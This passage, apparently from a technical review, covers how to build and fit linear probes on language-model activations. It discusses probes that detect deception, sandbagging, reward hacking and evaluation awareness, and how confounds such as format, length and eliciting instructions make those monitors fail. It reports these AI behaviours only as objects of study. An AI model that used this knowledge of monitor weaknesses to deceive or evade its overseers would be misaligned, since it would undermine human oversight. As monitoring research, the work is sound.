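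Each of their own pairs comes with a sentence or two of guidance. For example, they pair reward hacking with "genuine goal pursuit", and the guidance describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit. Pairing reward hacking with an honest failure to solve the task would probably give a different direction, which might be better for a monitor meant to distinguish cheating from incompetence.

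### Matched pairs

Two texts are a matched pair if they differ in the property and in as little else as possible. Without matching, the other differences can end up in the direction. Here the first coordinate stands for a character's profession and the second for honesty:

```
nurse:   honest (5, 1), deceptive (5, −1)
lawyer:  honest (2, 1), deceptive (2, −1)

matched, honest − deceptive:                 (0, 2) for both professions
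unmatched, honest nurse − deceptive lawyer:  (3, 2)
```

The unmatched direction depends more on profession than on honesty.

Scherbakov and colleagues used language models to write matched pairs for 1,036 concepts and their opposites, a dataset they call Feature Stories. For each pair of concepts, language and genre, a generator model invented ten setups, each with a protagonist and shared constraints. It then wrote two stories of 200 to 400 words from every setup, one for each side. The languages were English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German, and the ten genres included diaries, memos and fables. Two generators, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each covered every combination:

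```
5 languages × 10 genres × 10 setups × 2 generators = 1,000 stories per side
1,036 pairs × 2 sides × 1,000 = 2,072,000 stories
```

The whole set cost about $500, or $0.48 per pair. They then ran the stories through smaller models to compute their directions.

The same idea works for replies. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) uses four test sets for harmful replies. In three of them, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that only measures the prompt's topic gives both the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

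Besides being matched, the examples have to cover the situations in which the map will run. Checkervarty tagged each example by kind, trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others. With generated data, the AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. With real data, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. One kind of high-stakes conversation therefore represents the others fairly well, but a dataset for instruction-following needs examples of every kind of failure, such as unjustified refusal or contradicting a supplied document. Anyone with a tagged dataset can run this check before knowing what the deployed model's traffic looks like.

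### Labels

Feature Stories labels its stories by construction, so a story counts as deceptive if the generator was asked for a deceptive story. This takes little effort, but generators sometimes fail to produce what was requested. For harmful replies and instruction-following, Checkervarty required two language-model judges to agree with the construction label and verified 30–40% of the examples by hand.

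Using judges does not settle what the label should mean, however. The difficult case in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is role-play. If a model plays a conspiracy theorist and writes that the Moon landing was faked, the sentence matches the character's beliefs but contradicts the model's usual ones. Von Klinski and colleagues judged honesty by the usual beliefs, because a reader gets the same misinformation either way. To establish those beliefs, they sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and discarded questions on which its answers did not agree with the facts. If they had used the character's beliefs instead, every false reply in their role-play data would have been labelled "honest", and a map learned from the same activations would represent something different.

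### Layer and site

The layer with the highest AUROC on validation data (examples set aside for choices like this) may not be a good one to use, because the AUROC may be close to 1 at many layers, including early ones that mostly represent which words are present. Von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, which was a middle layer for most of the probes they rebuilt. For two probes, this rule selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. One of these probes is the difference between the activations at "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?", and two different words are easy to separate at any depth. For these two probes, they instead chose the layers by performance on a separate role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36.

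A validation set helps to choose a sensible layer only if the shortcuts in the training set fail on it. It also has to be separate from the final test set, since a layer picked from 40 for its score on the test data will look better than it is. The simplest alternative is to fix the layer in advance. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) always reads the middle layer.

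Most studies read the residual stream, which at any layer holds everything that earlier layers have added. A property that one layer has just computed may therefore be small beside the rest. Shah and colleagues preferred the output of a single attention module, which holds only what that module contributes, because their probes were slightly more accurate there, by 0.01 on test data and 0.05 on other datasets. Steering with the attention direction also produced safe replies to up to 100% of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for the residual stream.

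This is weak evidence for a general preference. Each probe had 20 prompts, a tenth of them for testing, so a difference of 0.01 means very little. The gap of 0.05 is more interesting, but it comes from one model, and the 100 harmful prompts and 100 maths problems differ in much more than harm. The residual stream is also more useful for later tests because the following layers receive it. It is a reasonable default, and the attention output is worth trying if a probe there does clearly better on matched data.

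### Tokens and pooling

A reply of 200 tokens gives 200 activations per layer, so you have to select one or combine them. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the last token of the reply's content. Von Klinski and colleagues read the special token that ends the model's turn, which is the same in every example, so its identity cannot reveal the label. The detector in *Did you lie?* (2026) adds a follow-up question asking whether the last message was a lie, and reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged all story tokens after the first 50. Checkervarty's probe averages the tokens' activations with learned weights.

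These choices can reverse a result. *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different* describes probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The test used 912 multiple-choice replies, first in their original form and then in a fixed template that kept only the selected answer. One probe used the average over the whole reply and another the average over its last four tokens:

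| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Someone who had tried only one of these would have concluded either that the template helps or that it hurts. The experiment doesn't show why they differ, because the template removes the reasoning as well as the formatting, and the main result comes from a single model with 3 billion parameters. A likely explanation is that the last four tokens of a 200-token reply make up only 2% of a whole-reply average, so almost everything in that average comes from the reasoning and layout.

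### Prompt format

The same story can reach a model as plain text, as a user's message or as the model's own reply. Scherbakov and colleagues compared five formats:

- the story alone
- the story after a description that names both concepts
- the story as a user's message
- the story as the assistant's reply to "Generate a short story"
- the story as the assistant's reply to a request that names both concepts

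They always averaged over the story's tokens alone. Across three model families, directions from two different formats had an average cosine of about 0.90 to 0.98, which corresponds to angles of about 26 to 11 degrees. They used base models for the two formats without chat markers and instruction-tuned models for the other three, which explains some of this gap.

Scherbakov and colleagues call the directions almost identical, which is fair for concepts such as comforting versus tormenting. The least stable pairs concerned how a reply is written, including verbosity, stating assumptions and mentioning one's own training. For these pairs, it is safer to collect activations in the format the deployed model will use.

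Format can matter far more when the map reads a single token. Von Klinski and colleagues trained two probes on the same true and false statements. The first used the last token of each bare statement, and the second used the end-of-turn token after each statement was presented as an assistant reply. On the role-play replies, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and the second had 0.90. The probes differed in both format and token, so either or both could explain the gap.

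A researcher can also use the format to draw the model's attention to the property. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes "prompted probing", which gives the model a description of the monitoring task and applies the probe to the resulting activations. This gives up part of a probe's compute savings, because the model has to process extra text.

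### Splitting the data

Both members of a matched pair should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise the map is tested on near-copies of its training texts, which can raise or lower the score depending on whether the copies share a label. Checkervarty also searched the generated sets for exact and near duplicates of the evaluation data and found none.

A random split leaves the same languages, genres and authors on both sides. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore left out one whole group at a time, built the direction from the remaining stories, and used it to classify the missing group. They also compared it with a direction built from the missing group alone. These are the medians, with ranges across three models:

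| Group left out | AUROC on that group | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One of two generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

Classification is barely worse in any row, but changing the generator rotates the direction by about 30 degrees. A shortage of stories cannot explain this rotation, because directions computed from two halves of the mixed data, each as large as one generator's share, had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Part of each direction must therefore reflect how a particular generator writes. Both generators also received the same instructions and the same two sample stories, so comparing them would not reveal habits that these encouraged in both.

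### How confounds enter

A confound is a property that varies with the label in the data but is not what the label names. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a clear example. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, and took the probes' accuracy as evidence that models recognise when they are being evaluated. But test questions usually come in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and user requests do not. To separate format from whether a prompt was a test, Devbunova rewrote user requests as benchmark questions and added conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark.

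Length was another possible shortcut, as the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median user request 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length ranges and sampled equally many user requests from each. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the table gives the share of prompts they classified as evaluation:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
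|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe in the first row measures format. Tone was not the shortcut, since rewriting user requests in an academic tone had almost no effect on the probe.

Devbunova concludes that the probe in the bottom row learned the context itself. That is less certain, because all the user requests came from one collection, ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe may instead have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter. It also classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both are benchmarks for evaluating safety.

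The instruction used to elicit a behaviour is harder to remove. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed the same sentence, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth, after a request to play an honest person and after a request to play a dishonest one. The two versions match in topic, length and wording, but the instruction still predicts the label, and the sentence labelled "dishonest" is true.

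Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of this type on their role-play data. Its AUROC was 0.86 when the true replies followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a prompt to play a character. When both kinds of reply followed the character prompt, it fell to 0.44. In another test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which means that they ranked the obedient wrong answers as more truthful. (The exception ranked answers backwards in other tests.)

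To fix this, they added training examples in which the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. They supplied both the right and wrong answers and labelled each by whether it was true. The resulting probe scored 0.98 under the shared character prompt and 1.00 on the formatting test. The formatting result is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break that link, but the character prompt result is good evidence that the link had caused errors. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie" detector was nearly perfect on all three of their confound tests but still scored 0.17 under the shared character prompt.

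Common confounds leave different traces:

| Confound | How it enters | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Harmful prompts concern weapons and harmless ones cooking | Harmless questions about weapons score high; AUROC is near 0.5 on replies to the same prompt |
| Length | One side has longer texts | Scores rise or fall with length within each label |
| Tone | Deceptive characters always sound nervous | A rewrite in another tone changes the score, though the content stays the same |
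| Refusal wording | The model refuses the harmful prompts, and the map reads its replies | Scores peak at phrases such as "I can't help"; refusals of harmless requests score high |
| Eliciting instruction | Only one side has a prompt that asks for lies | The same reply scores differently after a different instruction |

A quick general check is to train a classifier on only word counts, length and the dataset each example came from. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it measures anything beyond those features. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes could tell human from AI writing, but the cues were largely ordinary patterns of vocabulary and style. A dataset with human-written honest texts and AI-written deceptive ones would contain the same cues. In the sandbagging experiment, a score based only on each question's source dataset had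 an AUROC of 0.946.

When matching is impractical, deliberately varying the texts can help. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used synthetic texts in four languages, four lengths, four tones and four prompt styles. Probes trained on one variety and tested on another showed no significant loss of accuracy. But this only covers the factors someone thought to vary. In a post on the paper, the developers report that the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" triggered a false alarm.

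Cleaning up the direction afterwards is a weaker option. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split activations into many features, and kept those that differed most between the two sides. With difference-in-means directions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of four settings improved steering by 4 to 10 percentage points for five of six concepts and slightly worsened it for the sixth, refusal. Each concept had 50 prompts, so the gains amount to two to five prompts. The method also cannot remove a strong confound, because it keeps the features that differ most between the two sides.

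### Text the model wrote and text written for it

Text is on-policy if the model under study generated it, and off-policy if a person or another model wrote it. Feature Stories is off-policy for the models that read it. Off-policy text is easier to match and reuse, but a monitor usually has to evaluate text generated by the model it monitors.

Models process their own text differently from text supplied to them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens, was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. When they replaced the model's replies with those of another model, keeping the original model and chat format fixed, the activation patterns that track entropy and surprise moved to a nearly perpendicular subspace. This suggests that a probe could separate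 a model's own text from supplied text, so a dataset with self-written honest replies and supplied lies has a serious confound. The result does not show that directions for harm or deception also move.

It is hard to collect both truthful and deceptive replies on-policy, because models rarely lie unless the prompt asks them to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the model write a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt and used a judge to reject failures, which gave a verified pair for about 90% of prompts. They acknowledge that the result is not strictly on-policy. The instruction to lie predicts the label if you keep it in the context, but if you remove it before collecting activations, the model is reading a reply it would probably not have written without it.

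How much this matters seems to depend on the property. According to Checkervarty, a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues found that how data is generated matters most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form. That would make off-policy data riskier for deception than for, say, offensive language. However, von Klinski and colleagues' probe, trained entirely on supplied statements, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on replies the model wrote itself. Removing confounds may therefore matter more than who wrote the text. Off-policy training data is a reasonable choice if both classes are off-policy and the test set includes the model's own writing.

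### What to write down

The sandbagging experiment shows why recording only a layer and an AUROC is not enough. Its code had treated the rest of a half-written reply as a new message. The author could confirm that the main result held after the correction, but could not verify parts of the original run because some records were missing. A usable record includes at least the items in the table below. The examples come from Feature Stories with Qwen3-8B unless the table names another source.

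| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned |
| Property, opposite and sign | Genuine goal pursuit minus reward hacking, with the written guidance; positive means genuine pursuit |
| Origin of the texts | Both generators, the full prompts, temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 (the sampling settings), and at most ten retries per response |
| Labels | Set by the generation request; elsewhere, also the judges, the agreement rule and the share checked by hand |
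| Exact prompt format | The story as the assistant's reply to "Generate a short story" |
| Site, layer and how chosen | Residual stream, layer 22, which had the highest median AUROC with 128 stories per side |
| Tokens | Mean over the story's tokens after the first 50 |
| Exclusions and matching | Devbunova matched lengths in 30 ranges and removed answers that had leaked into rewritten questions |
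| Split | Which pairs, languages, genres and generators are in each part, and the result of the duplicate search |
| Numerical details | Devbunova ran the model in 16-bit and the probes in 32-bit precision, scaled activations using the training data only, and set the random seed to 42 |

The archive should also include the texts and token positions, which let anyone recompute an average, because a saved average does not preserve the separate tokens.

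## Fitting the affine map

To fit the map, you choose the matrix W and the offset b from the saved activations and labels. The common methods optimise different things, and on the same data they can give quite different directions. An example with two coordinates shows most of the differences:

```
harmless prompts: mean (4, 0)
harmful prompts:  mean (6, 2)
variance within each group: 1 in the first coordinate, 4 in the second
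```

Both groups are equally common and normally distributed, and the two coordinates vary independently within each group. Harmful prompts average 2 higher in both coordinates, but the first coordinate is the more reliable sign of harm because it varies less within each group.

### One score from two groups

The difference in means is the simplest method. With μ₁ for the harmful average and μ₀ for the harmless one:

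```
w = μ₁ − μ₀ = (6, 2) − (4, 0) = (2, 2)

gap between the groups' average scores: w·(μ₁ − μ₀) = 8
variance of the score within each group: 2² × 1 + 2² × 4 = 20
gap / standard deviation = 8/√20 ≈ 1.79
AUROC = Φ(1.79/√2) ≈ 0.90
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two random examples, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score.

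This method has nothing to tune, works with few examples, and is fast. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) cites an average speed-up of about 46 times. The method's weakness is that it ignores the spread within the groups. Here it gives both coordinates the same weight, although the second has four times the variance.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this. It looks for the direction with the largest gap between the groups relative to the spread within them:

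```
maximise (w·(μ₁ − μ₀))² / wᵀΣw
solution: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), or any multiple of it
```

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. In the example, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just divides each coordinate by its variance:

```
w = (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5)
gap = 5, variance = 2² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 5
AUROC = Φ(√5/√2) ≈ 0.94
```

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models and notes that the result has the same direction as the difference in means when the variance is equal in all directions. Here the two directions have a cosine of 0.86, an angle of 31 degrees. In general, if the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 for κ = 4 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering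 in Language Models* (2026) uses one direction as a proxy for the other in its theory, under conditions that make them strongly correlated. With real activations, it is better to compute the cosine than to assume it is high.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, fits the probability of the label directly. With tᵢ = +1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones, it solves

```
minimise over w and b:
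average of log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²
```

The second term penalises long weight vectors. An example far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to the first term, so the solution depends mostly on examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side. For normally distributed groups with equal covariance, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the discriminant solution, here w = (2, 0.5) and b = −10.5, as the amount of data grows. Discriminant analysis makes better use of limited data when those assumptions hold, but logistic regression is safer when they don't, for example when harmful prompts vary much more than harmless ones.

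### Several scores at once

Ridge regression can fit a whole matrix W in one calculation, and its labels can be graded, such as a severity rating from 0 to 10. If yᵢ is the list of labels for example i, it solves

```
minimise over W and b: Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Whᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

W = YᵀH(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹
b = ȳ − Wh̄
```

Each row of H is an activation minus the average activation h̄, and the matching row of Y is that activation's list of labels minus the average ȳ. For labels with several categories, such as kinds of harm, Y can have one column per category, set to 1 for the right category and 0 for the others before subtracting ȳ.

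Fitting five scores together saves computation because they share one matrix inversion, but it does not help separate correlated concepts. Each row of W is fitted independently, so adding a column for deception to Y leaves the row for harm unchanged.

With a single yes-or-no label and no penalty, this method also gives the discriminant direction. In the example, with labels 0 and 1, the result is (2, 0.5) divided by 9, or about (0.22, 0.06).

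| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Needs no tuning and little data | Ignores the spread within groups |
| Linear discriminant | Best linear separation for normal groups with equal covariance | Needs a good estimate of the covariance |
| Logistic regression | Gives probabilities and makes fewer assumptions about the groups | Needs a penalty when the training data are separable |
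| Ridge regression | Handles graded labels and many scores cheaply | Penalises very confident correct scores, because it aims for the exact label |

### What the offset does

With w = (2, 0.5), the harmless average scores 8 and the harmful average scores 13. An offset of −10.5 puts zero halfway between them:

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Share of harmless prompts above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
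| Without offset | 8 | 13 | More than 99.9% |
| With b = −10.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | 13% |

The AUROC is 0.94 in both rows, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would flag practically everything in the first case.

Leaving out the offset during fitting is worse, because it changes the direction too. If we use least squares to fit labels of +1 and −1 with w·h alone, we get w = (0, 1/6), which ignores the more reliable first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.76. The first coordinate is large and positive in both groups, so it is hard to use for telling them apart without an offset. Subtracting the average activation before fitting avoids the problem.

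The right offset also depends on how common each class is. If only 1 in 100 prompts is harmful, the offset that gives correct probabilities is −10.5 + ln(1/99) ≈ −15.1. An offset from a balanced training set will therefore overstate the probability of harm in ordinary traffic. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse logistic regression with a fixed set of concept examples and a growing number N of random comparison examples. They find that the direction stabilises while the offset keeps falling, roughly as −ln N.

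Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, show that the offset also matters for interventions. Many methods treat the zero vector as the absence of a concept. But models usually show some typical level of a behaviour rather than none, and typical activations are often far from zero. Marshall and colleagues therefore measure a concept from a reference activation v₀:

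```
α = r·(h − v₀) / r·r

r = (2, 2), v₀ = harmless average (4, 0)
α = 0 at the harmless average, α = 1 at the harmful average
```

This score is affine, with offset −r·v₀/(r·r) = −1. Ordinary ablation removes the projection measured from the zero vector instead, and in the example it moves both averages to a place where neither group usually lies:

```
ordinary ablation of r:           (4, 0) → (2, −2) and (6, 2) → (2, −2)
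then add the projection of v₀:    (2, −2) + (2, 2) = (4, 0)
```

The point (2, −2) is two standard deviations from the harmless average in the first coordinate and one in the second. The correction moves both averages to the harmless average, and adding r then moves them to the harmful one. Marshall and colleagues call the full procedure affine concept editing and tested it on refusal in ten models. In one of them, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ordinary ablation produced strings of numbers and fragments, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Ordinary ablation works in many transformers, so the damage from omitting the reference point seems to depend on where the model's activations lie. The corrected scale was still imperfect, since control in Llama 3 8B was most complete at α = −0.5 and 1.5, not at 0 and 1.

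### Reading a property and describing it

The best direction for reading harm in the example is (2, 0.5), but harmful activations differ from harmless ones by (2, 2). In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why these two vectors differ. They use "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "pattern" for the way the data change with the signal.

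Their simplest case has two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because only the first sensor contains the signal. The filter gives the second sensor a weight of equal size to cancel the heartbeat, so someone who read the filter as a map of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second sensor contains it.

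*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the stronger point that when the data contain a signal and a distractor, such as the heartbeat, the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. The weights have to turn when the distractor changes direction, but they only need rescaling when the signal does.

For a single score, multiplying the covariance by the weights converts a filter into a pattern:

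```
Σw = (1 × 2, 4 × 0.5) = (2, 2)
```

This returns the difference in means exactly. For several scores, Haufe and colleagues derive a general formula, which in the notation used here is

```
A = CWᵀ(WCWᵀ)⁻¹
```

C is the covariance of all the activations from both groups combined. Column j of A is the average change in the activation when score j rises by one and the other scores stay the same. In the example, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), and A is (0.4, 0.4). The two groups' average scores differ by 5, and 5 × (0.4, 0.4) is again (2, 2).

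In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to concept vectors in image networks. They fit the pattern by predicting the activations from the label, and proved that for a yes-or-no label the result is the difference between the two classes' mean activations. In three datasets with artificial or controlled concepts, such as a timestamp added to photos of skin lesions, the patterns were closer than classifier weights to the true concept direction at every layer, but the classifier weights separated the examples better. The comparison with the "true" direction somewhat favors the patterns, since that direction was itself the difference between activations with and without the concept.

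Their experiments on removing a shortcut are more independent evidence. They fine-tuned networks to stop relying on the timestamp, representing it with either the pattern or a linear classifier's weights. In VGG16, the share of the prediction attributed to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with the weights of four linear classifiers. In two other networks, the pattern's advantage was at most 0.03.

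An affine map therefore has two candidate subspaces. The rows of W span the subspace it reads, and the columns of A span the subspace it describes. They coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions, and can otherwise be far apart. The difference matters as soon as you remove one of them:

| Removed from every activation | What happens to the groups | Best AUROC still possible |
|---|---|---|
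| Projection onto (2, 0.5), the direction read | The fitted score becomes constant, but the averages still differ | 0.70 |
| Projection onto (2, 2), the direction described | The averages coincide | 0.50 |

Removing the direction that a probe reads makes that probe useless without removing the information. The rows of W are the right choice for a monitor, but the columns of A are the better starting point for ablation, steering, and describing what an activation looks like when the property is present.

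The distinction between weights and patterns also affects claims about geometry. Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 for 55 kinds of harm, but they measured the weights of their probes, and the patterns could have a different rank. The right singular vectors of Pan and colleagues' map of training shifts are likewise the directions the map reads. A low cosine between one paper's probe weights and another's difference in means may reflect only the covariance of the activations, so it is safer to convert both to patterns before comparing them.

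A pattern's weakness is that it includes everything that varies with the score. If harmful prompts are also longer, the pattern includes length, which the weights can sometimes cancel. The pattern also changes with the prompts used to estimate C, even if W stays fixed.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

So far the example has assumed that we know the means and variances exactly. In practice we have to estimate them, often from a few hundred examples with 4,096 coordinates each. With 200 examples in two groups, the estimated within-class covariance has rank at most 198, so it has no inverse and the discriminant formula fails. Logistic regression has a different problem. If the 200 points are in general position, many hyperplanes separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the map has found a real difference between the groups.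 Without a penalty, scaling up the weights of a separating hyperplane keeps reducing the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

Having slightly more examples than dimensions does not solve the problem, because small variances are hard to estimate and the discriminant formula divides by them. Suppose we add a third coordinate that has nothing to do with harm:

```
third coordinate: true difference 0, true variance 0.01
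in a small sample: difference 0.05, variance 0.005

discriminant weights: (2/1, 2/4, 0.05/0.005) = (2, 0.5, 10)
after adding 1 to every variance: (2/2, 2/5, 0.05/1.005) ≈ (1, 0.4, 0.05)
```

The useless coordinate gets the largest weight until we add a constant to the variances. This is what the ridge penalty does, and shrinking the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix has the same effect. With n examples, the penalty λ adds λ/n to each variance in the original example:

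| λ/n | Direction of w, up to scale | AUROC | Cosine with difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 4 | (8, 5) | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 | (8, 7) | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Very large | (1, 1) | 0.90 | 1 |

The penalty moves the solution from the discriminant direction towards the difference in means. If the means and variances were known exactly, this would only reduce accuracy, but when they are estimated from few examples it usually helps, which partly explains why the plain difference in means does so well in practice. The best penalty balances these effects and has to be chosen on validation data, ideally by holding out whole groups of examples.

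When n is much smaller than the number of dimensions, the equivalent formula W = Yᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹H takes less compute, since it inverts an n × n matrix. Another common approach is to fit the map using only the directions in which the activations vary most. This is risky for safety properties because it would discard the refusal directions that Reblitz-Richardson measured, which were in the lowest tenth by variance.

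The units of the coordinates matter too. Pahde and colleagues prove that if you multiply one coordinate by a factor, the pattern's entry grows by that factor while the weight from unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by it. Multiplying the first coordinate of the example by 10 gives

```
difference in means:    (20, 2)
discriminant direction: (0.2, 0.5)
cosine: 0.46 instead of 0.86
```

Scaling up a coordinate doesn't change the discriminant scores, because its weight shrinks to compensate. It does change a penalised fit, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before fitting, with the scale set from the training data only, is a reasonable precaution. Comparing the resulting direction with others, or adding it to the model's activations, then requires undoing the rescaling first.

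### Correlated concepts and perpendicular axes

Safety properties tend to occur together. A phishing email is both harmful and deceptive, for example. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are harmful, and the activations represent harm and deception separately:

```
harm adds (1, 0) to the activation, deception adds (0, 1)
80% of harmful texts are deceptive, but only 20% of harmless ones

difference in means for harm:      (1, 0.6)
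difference in means for deception: (0.6, 1)
cosine: 0.88
```

The two fitted directions nearly coincide, although the true ones are perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found this in image networks trained on photos of celebrities. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both appear mostly in pictures of men. Adding the necktie direction to an image could also add a moustache.

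Their solution is to add a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular:

```
total loss = fitting loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²
```

In this formula, the rows of C are the concept directions, scaled to length one. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular and the average AUROC had hardly changed. Erogullari and colleagues warn that too large an α is likely to produce random perpendicular directions that no longer match the concepts, and they suggest stopping when the AUROC drops.

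However, a stable AUROC is weak evidence that the new directions are right, because in thousands of dimensions many directions separate the same examples about equally well. Forcing the axes to be perpendicular also assumes that the model represents the concepts that way. If deception really added (0.6, 0.8), the true directions would not be perpendicular, and a perpendicular pair would be wrong for at least one of them.

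The result of the traditional step-by-step method also depends on the order of the directions, because the method keeps the first direction and removes from the second its projection onto the first. If we keep (1, 0.6) for harm, the direction for deception becomes (−0.28, 0.47), and the deception score goes down when a text is harmful.

A better solution in most cases is to predict the activation from both labels together:

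```
h ≈ b + y₁a₁ + y₂a₂
```

Here y₁ and y₂ are the labels for harm and deception. The fit estimates a₁ from texts that differ in harm but not in deception, so with enough data a₁ recovers (1, 0), and likewise a₂ recovers (0, 1). The fit works just as well if the true directions overlap, as long as their effects are additive. However, a correlation of ρ between the labels multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.6 for the correlation of 0.6 in this example and about 10 for 0.95. With a correlation as high as 0.95, the dataset needs more texts with only one of the two properties.

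Perpendicular axes are still useful for calculation. Replacing the original directions with perpendicular ones that have the same span leaves the subspace and all projections onto it unchanged. But the new axes mix the original concepts, so the named scores should keep their original directions. The scores can still be correlated when the rows of W are perpendicular, because the covariance of the scores is WCWᵀ, where C is the covariance of the activations.

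### Building the basis from sparse autoencoder features

The methods above need a label for every axis. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, need only one, which separates safe responses from unsafe ones, and take the axes from a sparse autoencoder that someone has already trained. Each feature of such an autoencoder has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. Their method, SAILS, has four steps:

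1. Run safe and unsafe responses through the model and the autoencoder.
2. Select the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets.
3. Collect their decoder directions and use principal component analysis to keep enough components for 80% of the variance among them.
4. Convert the result into perpendicular vectors of length one.

If U contains these vectors as columns, Uᵀ(h − v₀) is an affine map that gives one score per column. Its axes no longer correspond to individual named features, because the third step mixes them. That step can also lose information, because standard implementations of principal component analysis subtract the average first, which removes whatever all the selected directions share.

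Wang and colleagues use the basis to start fine-tuning, not to calculate scores. They also give a theorem to explain why the autoencoder is necessary. If the true safety subspace has r dimensions, a single difference in means always has a recovery error of √(r − 1), while SAILS can make the error as small as you like with a good enough autoencoder.

The theorem is correct, but it compares the two approaches unfairly, because the first estimate is one vector and the second is many. Any single vector inside an r-dimensional subspace, including a single decoder direction, has an error of √(r − 1). A fairer comparison would use r differences in means, for example one for each kind of harm. The theorem also assumes that only safety features differ between the safe and unsafe responses, which rules out confounds, and that the autoencoder has a dedicated feature for each relevant concept.

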